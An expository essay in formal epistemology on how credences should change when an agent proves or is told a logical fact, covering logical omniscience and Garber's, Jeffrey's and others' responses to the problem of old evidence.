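# How Credences Should Change When an Agent Proves or Is Told a Logical Fact

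## Learning a fact that could not have been false

Logical learning is coming to accept a logical or mathematical fact by proving it, calculating it or hearing it from someone who has. Such a fact could not have been false, but people are often unsure of it beforehand and surer afterwards, and their opinions on other matters change too. How far those opinions should change, and by what rule, is a question in formal epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies belief and evidence with mathematical tools. The question is awkward for the field's standard theory, Bayesian epistemology, which assumes that a rational person was certain of the fact all along. Philosophers have proposed three main rules to fill this gap. Separately, mathematicians and computer scientists have built an algorithm, the logical inductor, that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and revises them as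 proofs come in.

### Credences and the norms on them

Bayesians represent a person's confidence in a claim by a credence, a number from 0 (certain that the claim is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). Someone who is 70% sure she switched off the gas has a credence of 0.7 that she did. Some combinations of credences seem wrong whatever the facts are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) gives the example of a reader who is more confident that George Eliot wrote more than six novels than that she wrote more than five.

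Probabilism is the norm that excludes such combinations. It requires credences to obey the probability axioms, which Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, sets out in three clauses. Every logical truth gets credence 1. Every logical falsehood gets credence 0. And for any claims A and B, with c(A) standing for the credence in A,

c(A or B) = c(A) + c(B) − c(A & B).

The verdict on the Eliot reader follows from these clauses, because they rule out being more confident in a claim than in anything it entails.

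Probabilism concerns credences at a single time. For change over time Bayesians add conditionalization: on learning E, and nothing beyond E, the new credence in any claim X is the old credence in X given E, which is

c(X | E) = c(X & E) / c(E).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes conditionalization on E in steps. The agent first drops her credence in every possibility where E is false to zero, then multiplies the remaining credences by a common factor so that they sum to 1. For example, a person with credence 0.8 in E and 0.4 in X & E moves to 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 in X when she learns E.

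The older argument for obeying either norm, due to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, is based on bets. It assumes that someone with credence 0.75 in A will pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if A is true. Suppose, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy example, that she also has credence 0.30 in not-A and so pays $30 for a ticket worth $100 if A is false. She has spent $105 on two tickets that together return exactly $100. Philosophers call this a Dutch book, a set of bets that are acceptable individually but together guarantee a loss. The conclusion is that credences open to a Dutch book are irrational.

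People who plan not to conditionalize are also vulnerable to a Dutch book. Staffel and De Bona (2023), in *An Improved Argument for Superconditionalization*, give an example using the credences 0.8 and 0.4 from above. Their agent plans to have credence 0.4 in X on learning E, when she ought to have 0.5. She pays 0.40 now for a ticket that returns 1 if X and E are both true, and 0.08 for a ticket that returns 0.40 if E is false. If E turns out to be true, she will sell a ticket on X for 0.40, which cancels her first ticket and leaves her down 0.08. If E turns out to be false, the second ticket pays 0.40, she makes no later sale, and she is again down 0.08.

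The accuracy dominance argument, which James Joyce introduced in 1998, treats a credence as an estimate of a truth value (1 for true, 0 for false) and measures its error without reference to money, for example by squaring the difference. Credences are accuracy dominated if some alternative set of credences in the same claims is closer to the truth in every possible world. In an example constructed for this report, an agent has credence 0.75 in A and 0.30 in not-A. Her squared errors sum to 0.1525 if A is true and 1.0525 if A is false. With credences of 0.725 and 0.275, the sums would be 0.15125 and 1.05125. The second pair is only slightly more accurate, but it is more accurate in both cases, so we can see that the first pair was a poor choice without knowing whether A is true. Ray Briggs and Pettigrew later derived conditionalization in a similar way, by adding the inaccuracy of an agent's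 credences before she learns something to their inaccuracy afterward.

### Why a theorem changes nothing

Now let the thing learned be a logical truth, T. Since T holds in every logically possible world, c(T) = 1 and c(X & T) = c(X), so that for every claim X

c(X | T) = c(X & T) / c(T) = c(X).

Conditionalizing on T leaves every credence unchanged. Bayesians rely on this to rule out arbitrary changes of mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they usually do so by treating an agent who gets no new evidence as having learned a trivial logical truth. The theory therefore does not distinguish following the proof of a deep theorem from getting no new evidence.

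The problem arises because probabilism requires logical omniscience, which means being certain of every logical truth and recognizing every logical consequence. The Dutch book and accuracy arguments for probabilism both seem to support this requirement. Suppose an agent has credence 0.9 in a logical truth T and 0.1 in not-T. She will pay ten cents for a ticket that pays one dollar if not-T is true, and she will lose that money in every logically possible world. Raising her credence in T to 1 would also bring her closer to the truth in all of those worlds.

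Some Bayesians soften the demand by allowing gaps. They hold that a person need not have any credence in a given logical truth, but if she has one it must be 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this version of probabilism to de Finetti, Richard Jeffrey and Lyle Zynda. It spares her from holding opinions on infinitely many tautologies, but it doesn't help much with logical learning, which typically starts from an uncertain opinion. Pettigrew's example is a first-year student who has just learned to draw up truth tables and has to determine the status of Peirce's law, "if (if (if p then q) then p) then p". She understands the formula but is unsure of it at first, and she grows more confident as each of the table's four rows comes out true. This doesn't seem irrational, but every credence below 1 that she has along the way violates probabilism.

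### The remote digit of pi

The best-known example comes from the statistician Leonard Savage. *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (Hacking 1988, first published in 1967) opens with Savage's remark that a person who must risk money on a remote digit of π would "have to compute that digit" to comply fully with the theory, even if computing it costs more than the prize.

Most people who have not computed a distant digit of π would bet as if its ten possible values were equally likely. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, asks about digit number 10 to the power 100 and expects the reader to arrive at about 1/10. Dogramaci (2018), in *Rational Credence Through Reasoning*, asks how confident one should be that the trillionth digit is a 2, and calls a credence of 1/10 perfectly rational. But the digit follows logically from the definition of π and the axioms of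 arithmetic, so probabilism requires anyone certain of those to give the true value a credence of 1 and the other nine values a credence of 0.

Suppose, again as an illustration, that someone has credence 1/10 in each value of the digit. A bookmaker offers a ticket on each value for ten cents, and the ticket on the correct value pays one dollar. If she buys all ten, she breaks even. To make sure that she loses, the bookmaker has to hold back the winning ticket, which requires knowing the digit. Her loss is therefore certain only to someone who has already done the sum. This considerably weakens the Dutch book argument as a charge against her rationality. It is also close to the thought behind Hacking's own proposal, which lets the possibilities include some that are in fact impossible but that the agent has not yet excluded.

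Hacking also pointed out that Savage's difficulty is general. It affects logical consequence as much as logical truth, because the theory requires at least as much confidence in a conclusion as in the evidence that entails it. In the digit example, there is a known algorithm, but running it would take too much computation to be worthwhile. The difficulty also arises when nobody has an algorithm for finding out whether the hypothesis follows from the evidence, or when somebody has one but the person making the decision cannot access it.

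A common defence of probabilism is that it describes an ideal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes norms about how things ought to be from norms about what a person in a less than ideal position ought to do. On that distinction, it can be true that credences ought to fit together perfectly even if a person who has not noticed a misfit has no duty to repair it at once. Dogramaci doubts even the ideal, because certainty about the trillionth digit seems to be a matter of speed, memory or being well informed, which are virtues distinct from rationality. Even if omniscience is the right ideal, describing it does not settle what a mathematician who has just proved a lemma, and is still far from the ideal, should think next.

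In *Logical omniscience*, Schwarz raises a more radical doubt about whether such people lack any information at all. Suppose a weak chess player makes a move that allows checkmate in two. A friend could explain the mate step by step (the bishop can go there, which leaves two replies, and each of them loses), and none of the steps would be news to the player. Schwarz concludes that the player has the information but fails to access it, and so considers it misleading to model the player as giving some credence to an impossible situation in which the move was safe. This is a fair warning about the psychology, but a rule is still needed, since the player would bet differently on the game after the explanation and one can still ask which new odds are reasonable. Schwarz thinks a good answer needs a model of how agents store and retrieve information, and is unsure whether a simple one exists.

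### What a rule has to cover

The examples so far already differ in ways that matter for any rule. At least five kinds of episode count as logical learning:

- Finishing a proof. The agent had some credence in a conjecture, and now has a derivation of it.
- Running a calculation, as with the digit of π or the student's truth table. Here the agent can often list the possible results in advance, and her confidence may move at each step.
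- Being told a theorem. Pettigrew's student might learn an instance of Peirce's law from a logic tutor. That the tutor asserted it is an ordinary empirical fact, which could have been otherwise, even though the law could not.
- Noticing that a hypothesis implies known data. In 1915 Einstein worked out that general relativity entails the anomalous advance of Mercury's perihelion, the point of its orbit nearest the Sun. Astronomers had known of the anomaly for at least fifty years, and he rightly became more confident in the theory, a case that philosophers discuss as the problem of old evidence.
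- Grasping how a compound sentence relates to its parts.

Pettigrew imagines someone who has credences in only three sentences, A, B and C. C is the sentence "A or B", but she has not attended to its form. For all she has worked out, the three could be true or false in any combination, and she may without obvious fault be less confident in C than in A. Once she notices that C is "A or B", her credence in C must be at least as high as her credence in A and her credence in B, and no higher than their sum. She has clearly learned something, but none of the three sentences states it, so she has no prior credence in it and cannot conditionalize on it.

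### Three candidate rules

Daniel Garber and Richard Jeffrey keep conditionalization but also assign a credence to the sentence "H entails E", so an agent who discovers the entailment conditionalizes on that sentence. Hacking and Pettigrew expand the set of possibilities to include logically impossible worlds that the agent has not yet ruled out. On their view, agents learn a logical fact by eliminating some of these worlds and rescaling their credences in the remaining worlds. Dogramaci and Julia Staffel hold that good reasoning can justify a new credence directly, without any new evidence to conditionalize on.

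When judging a rule for changing credences after learning a logical fact, it helps to ask whether the rule gives a definite new credence, whether it suits agents with limited powers, and whether any argument shows that rationality requires it.

Requiring an agent's credences to be coherent does not settle how she should change them when she learns a logical fact. Suppose the agent in Pettigrew's example has credences of 0.3 in A, 0.4 in B and 0.2 in C (the numbers are invented). Once she grasps that C is "A or B", her credences are no longer coherent. She could restore coherence by keeping her credences in A and B and raising her credence in C to anything from 0.4 to 0.7, or by keeping her credence in C and lowering the other two. Conditionalization gives a more definite answer, but only because it starts from conditional credences, and the agent may have none that bear on a theorem she had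 never thought about.

A rule for agents with limited powers should not indirectly require them to be logically omniscient. Dogramaci takes up Gilbert Harman's observation that filling one's mind with trivial consequences of what one believes is "worse than pointless". The rule should therefore leave agents free to ignore most of what follows from their beliefs. It should also not require them to have a prior opinion about every proof they might one day meet.

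The Dutch book and accuracy arguments can show that the rule is rationally required only if they include logically impossible worlds that the agent has not ruled out. When applied to updating, both arguments assess a plan, which lists the credences the agent would adopt on each thing she might learn. A mathematician about to work on a conjecture plans to adopt one set of credences if she finds a proof and another if she finds a refutation, but only one of these outcomes is logically possible. If the arguments include only logically possible worlds, half of her plan applies in none of them, and the other half amounts to conditionalizing on a truth that should have had credence 1 from the start. If they also include impossible worlds, a defender of the rule has to explain why a loss in such a world should matter to the mathematician. Dogramaci avoids that burden because the rules in that account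 permit a credence but do not in general oblige anyone to adopt it.

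## Conditionalizing on a discovered entailment

Einstein's derivation of Mercury's anomalous perihelion advance made him more confident in general relativity without any new observation. The derivation gave 43 arcseconds per century, and the astronomers' figure was 45, give or take 5.

Glymour (1980), in *Why I Am Not a Bayesian*, turned this episode into an objection to the Bayesian account of evidence. On that account a piece of evidence E confirms a hypothesis H, for a given person, when c(H | E) is greater than c(H). But Einstein was already certain of the anomaly. With c(E) = 1, c(H & E) is the same as c(H), and so

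c(H | E) = c(H & E) / c(E) = c(H).

Conditionalizing on E therefore leaves every credence unchanged, as conditionalizing on a theorem does. Glymour thought this problem of old evidence was common in science. Copernicus argued from observations that astronomers had collected over millennia, and Newton argued for universal gravitation from Kepler's second and third laws, which were older than the *Principia*.

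Nobody is absolutely certain of an observation, but this uncertainty makes almost no difference. If H entails E, then c(H | E) = c(H)/c(E), so someone with credence 0.99 in E and 0.3 in H (invented figures) would raise their credence in H only to about 0.303 by conditionalizing on E.

A more promising reply asks how confident one would have been in E, and in H given E, if one had not already known E. This is easy for three tosses of a coin, because one can use the credences one had just before the tosses. Glymour pointed out that there is no such moment for Mercury's anomaly. Le Verrier computed it in the mid-nineteenth century, and Simon Newcomb got a substantially higher value around 1890. Both had cut off an infinite series without proving that it converged, so the whole anomaly could have been a mathematical error. In 1912 Eric Doolittle reached nearly Newcomb's value by a method that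 did not assume convergence. Van Fraassen (1988), in *The problem of old evidence*, adds that astronomers could have missed the anomaly only if science had developed very differently, and that we can only guess how such a community would have received Einstein's theory.

### What Einstein learned

In *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), Garber separates two questions that Glymour's argument conflates. The first is why Mercury's orbit still counts as good evidence for relativity today, when it no longer raises anybody's confidence. Garber is content to answer this with some version of the hypothetical credences just described. The second is what raised Einstein's confidence in 1915. That rise actually happened, so a credence Einstein might have had in other circumstances cannot explain it.

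Garber's answer is that Einstein learned that H entails E. This is plausible because old evidence makes a difference when a scientist devises a hypothesis for other reasons and only later finds that it entails the evidence. If she built the hypothesis specifically to yield E, pointing out that it does should not make her more confident in it, because she took that into account when she first decided how seriously to take it. A logically omniscient agent could never discover an entailment, so Glymour's result is correct for her. Garber concludes that the trouble comes from assuming that scientists are logically omniscient. He also finds this assumption absurd in itself, since not knowing the least prime above one million seems no more irrational to him than not knowing how many volumes the Library of Congress holds.

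Howson (2017), in *Putting on the Garber Style*, thinks that this answer misidentifies the evidence. Physicists, including Einstein, said that the motion of Mercury confirmed relativity, and Howson finds it bizarre that an entailment, which is at bottom a fact of arithmetic, should confirm a theory about gravity. His own calculation compares the probability of the anomaly given relativity (practically certain) with its probability given the classical theory (extremely improbable), ignoring that everyone already knew of the anomaly. But Howson agrees that the discovery of the entailment was almost certainly the immediate cause of the rise in confidence. His calculation is meant for a reasoner who already has the derivation, so it doesn't provide the rule that is still needed, whatever one calls the evidence, for getting from her credences before the derivation to her credences after it.

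Garber considers two ways of updating on a discovered entailment. The first, which he calls the evolving probability model, comes from the statistician I. J. Good. On learning that H entails E, the agent sets c(E | H) to 1 and adjusts her other credences until they are coherent again. Garber objects, first, that coherence alone doesn't determine whether c(H) should rise, fall or stay the same. Second, the model treats logical discoveries differently from empirical ones, on which she would conditionalize. Third, and most seriously, it changes nothing in the case that prompted the inquiry. Einstein was certain of E, so his c(E | H) was already 1.

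The second rule is ordinary conditionalization on X, the sentence "H entails E". This can change the agent's credences only if their credence in X was below 1, which probabilism seems to forbid if X is true.

### A language for the problem at hand

Garber avoids the prohibition by changing what the agent's credences are about. Many Bayesians picture a scientific robot with credences in every sentence of an ideal language that could express all of science and mathematics. Garber instead pictures a hand-held calculator into which a scientist with a particular problem enters only the few sentences she cares about and her credences in them. She enters general relativity as the single letter H, without its equations, although she relies on them when she decides what credence to give H.

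If H can be represented by an unanalysed letter, so can "H entails E". Garber formalizes this by starting with a language L, which contains atomic sentences (sentences with no internal structure) and everything one can build from them with "and", "or", "not" and "if". For every pair of sentences A and B in L, he adds a new atomic sentence, written A ⊢ B and read as "A entails B". He then closes the result under the same connectives to get a larger language, L*. The new atomic sentences cannot contain one another, so L* cannot express that A entails that B entails C.

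In this problem, the states of the world are all the ways of assigning true or false to the atomic sentences. X is false in some of these states, so a person with credence 0.25 in X can bet against it without losing in every state, and the Dutch book argument does not show that she is irrational. A bookmaker who had worked through the derivation could still win money from her, just as one who knew the remote digit of π could. If X is true, the states where it is false are logically impossible, like the worlds that agents eliminate on Hacking's and Pettigrew's view.

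So far X could mean anything. To tie it to its meaning Garber requires that credences respect modus ponens, the rule that takes one from A and "A entails B" to B:

c(A & B & [A ⊢ B]) = c(A & [A ⊢ B]).

This condition, which he calls K*, requires the agent to give no credence to A being true and entailing B while B is false. He prefers it to the simpler requirement that c(B | A & [A ⊢ B]) = 1 because it still applies when A & [A ⊢ B] has credence 0 and the conditional credence is undefined.

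Garber then proves three theorems about credences on L* that satisfy the probability axioms and K*.

The first lists eight consequences, which show that ⊢ behaves in several ways as an entailment should. For example, if c(A ⊢ B) = 1, then c(if A then B) = 1 and, where defined, c(B | A) = 1. The agent is certain that A is false given that B is false and A entails B, or given that A entails two sentences that contradict each other. She is certain of B given that B follows both from A and from not-A. Her credence in A given A ⊢ B approaches 0 as her credence in B approaches 0.

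Garber's second theorem is that at least one credence function on L* satisfies K* and gives every sentence A ⊢ B a value strictly between 0 and 1, except where A and not-B are both tautologies (sentences true on every assignment), in which case the value is 0. So an agent can be uncertain about practically every entailment at once and still be coherent. The function Garber builds to prove this is strange, though. For most sentences A, he lets A ⊢ B copy the credences of not-A, so that A and A ⊢ B are never true together and both sides of K* equal 0. An agent with these credences who learned that A entails B would therefore conclude that A is false, though Garber does not mention this. It would be unreasonable to reject relativity just because one learned that it entails some sentence B. But the function still proves the theorem, which only concerns whether such credences are possible.

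The function is no use for old evidence in any case, because on L it gives credence 1 to tautologies and nothing else, and Mercury's anomaly is not a tautology. The third theorem deals with this. Take any sentence A ⊢ B where B is not a contradiction, A does not truth-functionally entail not-B, and B does not truth-functionally entail A. Choose any numbers r and s strictly between 0 and 1. Then infinitely many credence functions on L* satisfy K* and have

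c(B) = 1, c(A ⊢ B) = r, c(A) = s, and c(A | A ⊢ B) > c(A).

The proof shows how to construct them. With B certain, four cases remain, depending on whether A and A ⊢ B are each true. If the two sentences were independent, the case where both are true would have probability rs. Garber makes it rs + ε, for a small positive ε. He subtracts ε from each of the two cases where only one sentence is true and adds ε to the case where both are false. The probabilities of A and A ⊢ B stay at r and s, but the two sentences are now positively correlated. In his example, r and s are both 0.4 and ε is 0.14, so learning the entailment raises the agent's credence in A from 0.4 to 0.3/0.4 = 0.75.

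### Two agents who learn the same entailment

The numbers in this example are invented, but they fit Garber's recipe. Two physicists are certain of E. Before anyone has done the derivation, the physicists divide their credence among the remaining cases as follows.

| Case | First physicist | Second physicist |
|---|---|---|
| H and X | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| H and not-X | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| not-H and X | 0.10 | 0.20 |
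| neither | 0.60 | 0.50 |

Both physicists have credence 0.3 in relativity (H) and 0.25 in the claim that it entails the anomaly (X), but the first has credence 0.15 in the conjunction of H and X, and the second has 0.05. Then somebody completes the derivation, and both conditionalize on X. The first physicist's credence in H doubles to 0.15/0.25 = 0.6, while the second's falls by a third to 0.05/0.25 = 0.2.

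In the recipe, r is 0.25 and s is 0.3 for both physicists, so if H and X were independent, the credence that both are true would be 0.075. ε is 0.075 for the first physicist and −0.025 for the second. Garber points out in a note that learning X lowers the credence in H when ε is negative and leaves it unchanged when ε is 0.

The second physicist breaks none of Garber's rules, and her pattern would be sensible for some hypotheses. Garber's example pairs an arbitrary hypothesis in biology with Kepler's laws. Someone who found that a theory of cell division entailed the laws of planetary motion might well suspect that the theory was flawed.

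So the model allows a rise in confidence without requiring one. In *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence*, Eells objects that the last step of Garber's argument shows that c(H | X) can exceed c(H), but not that it should in a case like Einstein's. Jeffrey tried to fill this gap by looking for conditions that guarantee a rise. Garber himself left the rest to historians, who would have to show that the scientists were at first unsure of the entailment, that their credences linked it to the theory in the right way, and that discovering it raised their confidence. He reports that when he presented the paper, Glymour, who had raised the problem of old evidence, suggested that the facts about Einstein fit this account.

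Glymour did not think this saved Bayesianism. In his book he had already agreed that what matters is the discovery of a logical or structural connection between theory and evidence. He thought the interesting work was describing that connection, and that the resulting degree of belief was at best a by-product. That is a reasonable view of what a theory of evidence should explain, but it does not help a physicist who wants to know how much more confident to be, whereas Garber's rule gives her a number.

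She can calculate this number, however, only if she has the four weights before she sees the proof. Garber assumes that an agent who encounters a new hypothesis can extend her credences to it and to its combinations with the sentences already in her language. This is a mild idealization for a physicist who has already wondered whether relativity might explain Mercury's orbit. But someone who first thinks of the connection when she reads the derivation has no earlier c(H | X) to adopt. She could ask herself afterward what it would have been, but she would be guessing at credences she never had, which is the sort of guess Garber wanted to avoid in explaining the events of 1915.

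### What the agent must still know

Garber's agent can be unsure what entails what, but she must still be certain of every truth-functional tautology of L*. Peirce's law is one such tautology. It has the form "if A then B", where A is "if (if p then q) then p" and B is p. If p and q are sentences of her language, the student working out the law's truth table must have credence 1 in the law before she fills in a single row. She can still doubt the separate sentence A ⊢ B, in which case she is certain that the conditional is true but unsure whether it is true as a matter of logic.

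Garber replies that there is no formal contradiction, because truth and validity are different. He concedes that there seems to be an informal one, and offers an optional extra rule for anyone bothered by it: whenever "if A then B" is a tautology of L, c(A ⊢ B) = 1. He thinks this rule would do little harm, because the entailments that scientists discover between theories and data are seldom truth-functional. They usually depend on quantifiers ("every", "some") and on a richer background language in which H and E have their full content. That is a fair defense in the Mercury case, but the rule prevents the account from modeling what the student learns from her truth table, since she would already have credence 1 in the entailment.

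Eells objects to Garber's choice of which logical facts the agent must know. Garber requires her to be certain of every tautology of L*, including those too long for anyone to recognize. Yet "for all x, if Fx then Fx", which anyone can see is true, would be an atomic sentence, so she could give it any credence. Eells thinks the requirement should depend on how complex a logical fact is, though he does not offer a measure of complexity.

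He also describes a case in which the arbitrariness is hard to ignore. Suppose that H and E, written out in full, are long truth-functional compounds and that H entails E by virtue of their form. In the calculator they are single letters, so the agent may doubt the entailment. But L* also contains a pair of sentences with exactly the same form as H and E, written out in full, and she must be certain of the conditional connecting them. It is hard to see how she could recognize the pattern in one pair and miss it in the other, which Howson calls "selective blindness".

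How much this matters depends on the number of atomic sentences. With only H, E and X in the calculator there are eight possible states, and certainty about E reduces them to four, few enough to work through by hand. With thirty atomic sentences there are more than a billion. The hand-held calculator is therefore a fairly realistic model of someone thinking about one discovery, but a poor model of everything she believes. Skipper and Bjerring make a deeper criticism in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, which is that restricting the language misdescribes why people fall short of omniscience. People can usually formulate the sentences they need, but they lack the time and mental resources to reason through all the consequences.

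### Does the new sentence mean "entails"?

Van Fraassen objects to the sentence X itself. Suppose a Bayesian insists that whenever a scientist rationally changes her mind, she must have conditionalized on something. In the case of Mercury, he says that Einstein must have learned some proposition, and he gives it a name. Naming the proposition does not solve the problem. Garber's proposal is better only if he has shown that the proposition is that H entails E, and K* is the only part of the mathematics that connects the proposition with entailment.

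Van Fraassen argues that K* is far too weak for this. Conjunction satisfies it, since B follows from A together with "A and B". So does the material conditional, "not-A or B". Neither could be what Einstein learned. He did not discover that relativity was true and that Mercury's perihelion advances, and he had been certain of "not-H or E" for as long as he had been certain of E.

The Mercury case supports van Fraassen even more than he claims. When c(E) = 1, c(H & E & X) equals c(H & X) for any X, so the constraint on this sentence holds automatically. The table for the two physicists would still satisfy the constraint if X were "it rained in Zurich on Tuesday".

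The natural remedy is to add a second rule from elementary logic, conditional proof, which says that if one can derive B from A, one may assert that A entails B. Van Fraassen (2011), in *Logic and the Philosophy of Science*, states the rule in terms of credences. Let c′ be any credence function that the agent could reach from c as new evidence arrives. If c′(B | A & K) = 1 for every such c′ and every background claim K, wherever this is defined, then c(A ⊢ B) should already be 1.

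He then proves that the remedy fails because it collapses A ⊢ B into the material conditional, assuming that learning never raises a credence from 0, which is true of conditionalization. The proof has two halves.

- By K*, the agent gives credence 0 to the case where A ⊢ B is true, A is true and B is false. So A ⊢ B is never more probable than "not-A or B".
- Suppose that she learns "not-A or B". Her credence in "A and not-B" falls to 0 and can never recover, so from then on B is certain given A, whatever else she learns. By the new rule she must now be certain of A ⊢ B. So A ⊢ B is certain given "not-A or B".

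Together these mean that X and "not-H or E" have the same credence in every situation. Einstein was certain of E, so he was also certain of "not-H or E", and therefore of X. Because he was already certain of X, he could not discover it, and the problem of old evidence returns.

Garber has a good answer to the first part of the criticism. On the local reading, the physicist supplies the meaning of every sentence in the calculator from outside, including H's meaning as a theory of gravity. She does this when she sets her credences and when she decides, by checking a derivation, that X is true. K* only excludes some credences that would make no sense given that meaning, and Garber says in a note that it does not guarantee that ⊢ is a kind of implication. He lists further conditions one could add, such as that A ⊢ C must be at least as probable as the conjunction of A ⊢ B and B ⊢ C. Each added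 condition brings the agent closer to omniscience, so Garber has a reason to stop early.

Garber also allows other readings of ⊢, such as "B is a positive instance of A". Van Fraassen replies that these do not even satisfy modus ponens. For example, a gas with pressure 2, volume 4 and temperature 8/r is an instance of the law PV = rT, but the law could be true even if no gas were in that condition. Van Fraassen is right, but Garber introduces K* only for readings on which ⊢ is some kind of implication. Eells defends Garber for leaving the reading open, arguing that scientists in different historical cases may have discovered different relations.

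The rule that van Fraassen adds for the proof seems too strong for entailment. It would require an agent who is certain of Mercury's anomaly, and will remain so, to be certain that "all swans are white" entails it. Garber had already considered and rejected a condition with this effect, that c(A ⊢ B) = 1 whenever c(if A then B) = 1. He notes that one can be sure of a conditional merely because one is sure that A is false. In logic, conditional proof establishes what follows from a set of premises, not what somebody is sure of.

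Van Fraassen expects a defender to want to weaken the rule by letting c′ include credence functions that are not certain of E. He objects that these would be the credences we might have had without the old evidence, and that nobody can say what those are. But the rule could instead cover every coherent credence function on the local language that satisfies K*, whether or not the agent would ever have had it. Neither he nor Garber discusses this option. It requires no speculation about alternative histories, and van Fraassen grants that the class of all probability functions is intelligible. For sentences of L, the rule would then apply only when "if A then B" is a tautology, which makes it the same as Garber's optional extra rule. H and E are separate letters, so "if H then E" is not a tautology and the physicist remains free to doubt X.

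This would make conditional proof compatible with logical learning. It would not put the meaning of "entails" into the mathematics, but Garber thinks the meaning doesn't need to be there. The drawback is that the mathematics cannot explain why the derivation should have impressed Einstein. That depends on how he connected X with H beforehand, and Garber's axioms and K* would have allowed him to connect them in the opposite way.

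## When a discovered entailment raises confidence in a hypothesis

Garber's rules allow one physicist to double her confidence in relativity on learning that it entails the anomaly in Mercury's orbit, and another to lose a third of hers on learning the same thing. To show that confidence ought to rise, a defender of the model must add a condition on the agent's earlier credences, one that Einstein plausibly met. As before, H is the hypothesis, E the old evidence and X the sentence "H entails E".

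By Bayes' theorem, c(H | X) exceeds c(H) exactly when c(X | H) exceeds c(X | not-H), which means the agent thinks H is more likely to entail E if H is true than if it is false. Jeffrey, in *Bayesianism with a Human Face* (1983), credits this point to Garber and applies it to Newton, who expected universal gravitation to account for the tides if it was true, and probably not otherwise. Jeffrey's contrasting example is a theory of acupuncture that turns out to entail the correct value of the gravitational red shift, an effect of gravity on light. This discovery would count against the theory, because the most likely explanation is that the theory is inconsistent and so entails everything.

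The clue only restates the rise in other terms, however. Jeffrey wanted conditions from which one could derive it.

### Jeffrey's derivation

Jeffrey doubted that Newton knew the detailed facts about the tides when he formulated his theory. He conjectured that Newton hoped to show that the theory implied the truth about the tides, whatever that might be. To represent this, Jeffrey takes a set of mutually exclusive claims about the tides, one of which is true. David Lewis suggested to him that Newton was at first fairly sure that the theory implied one of these claims, but didn't know which one, or whether it was true. Jeffrey proves that an agent who is certain that a hypothesis H implies some claim in the set will become more confident in H on learning that H implies the true one, unless she was already certain that it did.

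The smallest set of this kind contains only E and not-E. Let Y be the sentence "H entails not-E". The derivation then takes four steps.

1. The agent is certain of E, so c(not-E) = 0.
2. She respects modus ponens, so her credence in H & Y is the same as her credence in H & Y & not-E, which is 0.
3. She is certain that X or Y is true. If H is true and X is false, Y must therefore be true, and step 2 gives that case credence 0. So c(H & not-X) = 0.
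4. It follows that c(H & X) = c(H), and therefore c(H | X) = c(H)/c(X).

If c(H) is above 0 and c(X) is below 1, learning X raises the agent's credence in H. For example, an agent with credence 0.3 in H and 0.6 in X moves to 0.5 in H. Modus ponens adds a constraint only for Y, because it holds automatically for X when E is certain.

The reasoning resembles an ordinary experimental test. The agent thinks that H must make some prediction about Mercury, and that she will have to give H up if the prediction is wrong. The less confident she was that H would make the right prediction, the more her confidence in H rises when she learns that it does. An agent who built H by conjoining E with some speculation does not become more confident in H, since for her c(X) = 1 from the start.

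Neither physicist in the earlier example meets Jeffrey's condition, because both gave some credence to H being true without entailing E, which step 3 rules out. The theorem therefore does not apply to the first physicist, although her confidence doubled.

### Could Einstein have been certain that the theory would decide the matter?

In *Bayes or Bust?* (1992), John Earman objected that Einstein had no reason to be certain of "X or Y". A theory can leave a question open. Howson, for instance, takes "general relativity" in the Mercury case to mean a static, spherically symmetric field around the Sun, with Mercury as a point moving through it along a geodesic (the path of a freely falling body). That is much more specific than the theory's general equations, and someone who had not yet done the calculations could reasonably suspect that the equations alone would imply nothing about Mercury.

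Kinney (2017), in *Inductive explanation and Garber–Style solutions to the problem of old evidence*, restates Earman's replacement. It keeps certainty about E and modus ponens for Y, lets the agent doubt both entailments, and requires only that

c(H | X) > c(H | not-X & not-Y).

In words, the agent is more confident in H if H entails the evidence E than if H entails neither E nor not-E. Her present credence in H is an average over three cases: H entails E (this is X), H entails neither, or H entails not-E. Her credence in H is lower in the second case than in the first, and it is 0 in the third. The average is therefore below c(H | X), so learning X raises her credence in H.

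Suppose an agent gives these cases credences of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, and her credence in H is 0.5 given the first, 0.3 given the second and 0 given the third. Her overall credence in H is 0.15 + 0.15 + 0 = 0.3, and learning X raises it to 0.5.

Earman's condition is much easier to accept than Jeffrey's, but Jan Sprenger has argued that it is circular, and his objection has some force. If the agent gives Y no credence, the condition becomes c(H | X) > c(H | not-X), which is equivalent to the conclusion that X raises her credence in H. If she gives Y some credence, the condition is slightly stronger than that conclusion.

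Jeffrey's paper already contains a theorem that is less open to this charge. John Etchemendy had pointed out to him that an agent might be surprised to learn that H implies anything about the tides. With help from Etchemendy and Calvin Normore, Jeffrey replaced certainty that it does with two weaker conditions. For the set containing E and not-E, the agent must give some credence to H getting the matter wrong, so c(Y & not-X) > 0. Learning merely that H implies *something* about the matter must also not make her more doubtful of H, so c(H | X or Y) ≥ c(H).

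Since c(H & Y) = 0, her credence in H & (X or Y) is the same as her credence in H & X. The second condition therefore gives c(H & X) ≥ c(H) × c(X or Y). By the first condition, c(X or Y) is greater than c(X), so c(H & X) > c(H) × c(X). Dividing by c(X) gives c(H | X) > c(H), so learning X raises her confidence in H.

The agent with the invented figures satisfies both conditions. If she learned only that H has some implication for Mercury's orbit, her credence in H would be 0.15/0.5 = 0.3, the same as before. Learning that the implication is correct raises it to 0.5. Earman's condition covers more agents, since it follows from Jeffrey's two whenever the agent thinks H might imply nothing about the orbit. But Jeffrey's premises concern what she would think before finding out whether H's implication is correct, so they come closer to explaining why a correct implication should raise her credence.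 They also exclude the acupuncture theory, because discovering that it implies anything about light and gravity would itself be a reason to doubt it.

### From entailment to explanation

Many scientific theories make the evidence probable without entailing it. In *A New Garber-Style Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence* (2015), Stephan Hartmann and Branden Fitelson therefore replace "H entails E" with "H adequately explains E". Kinney adds that this must mean that H would explain E if H were true, since a false theory explains nothing.

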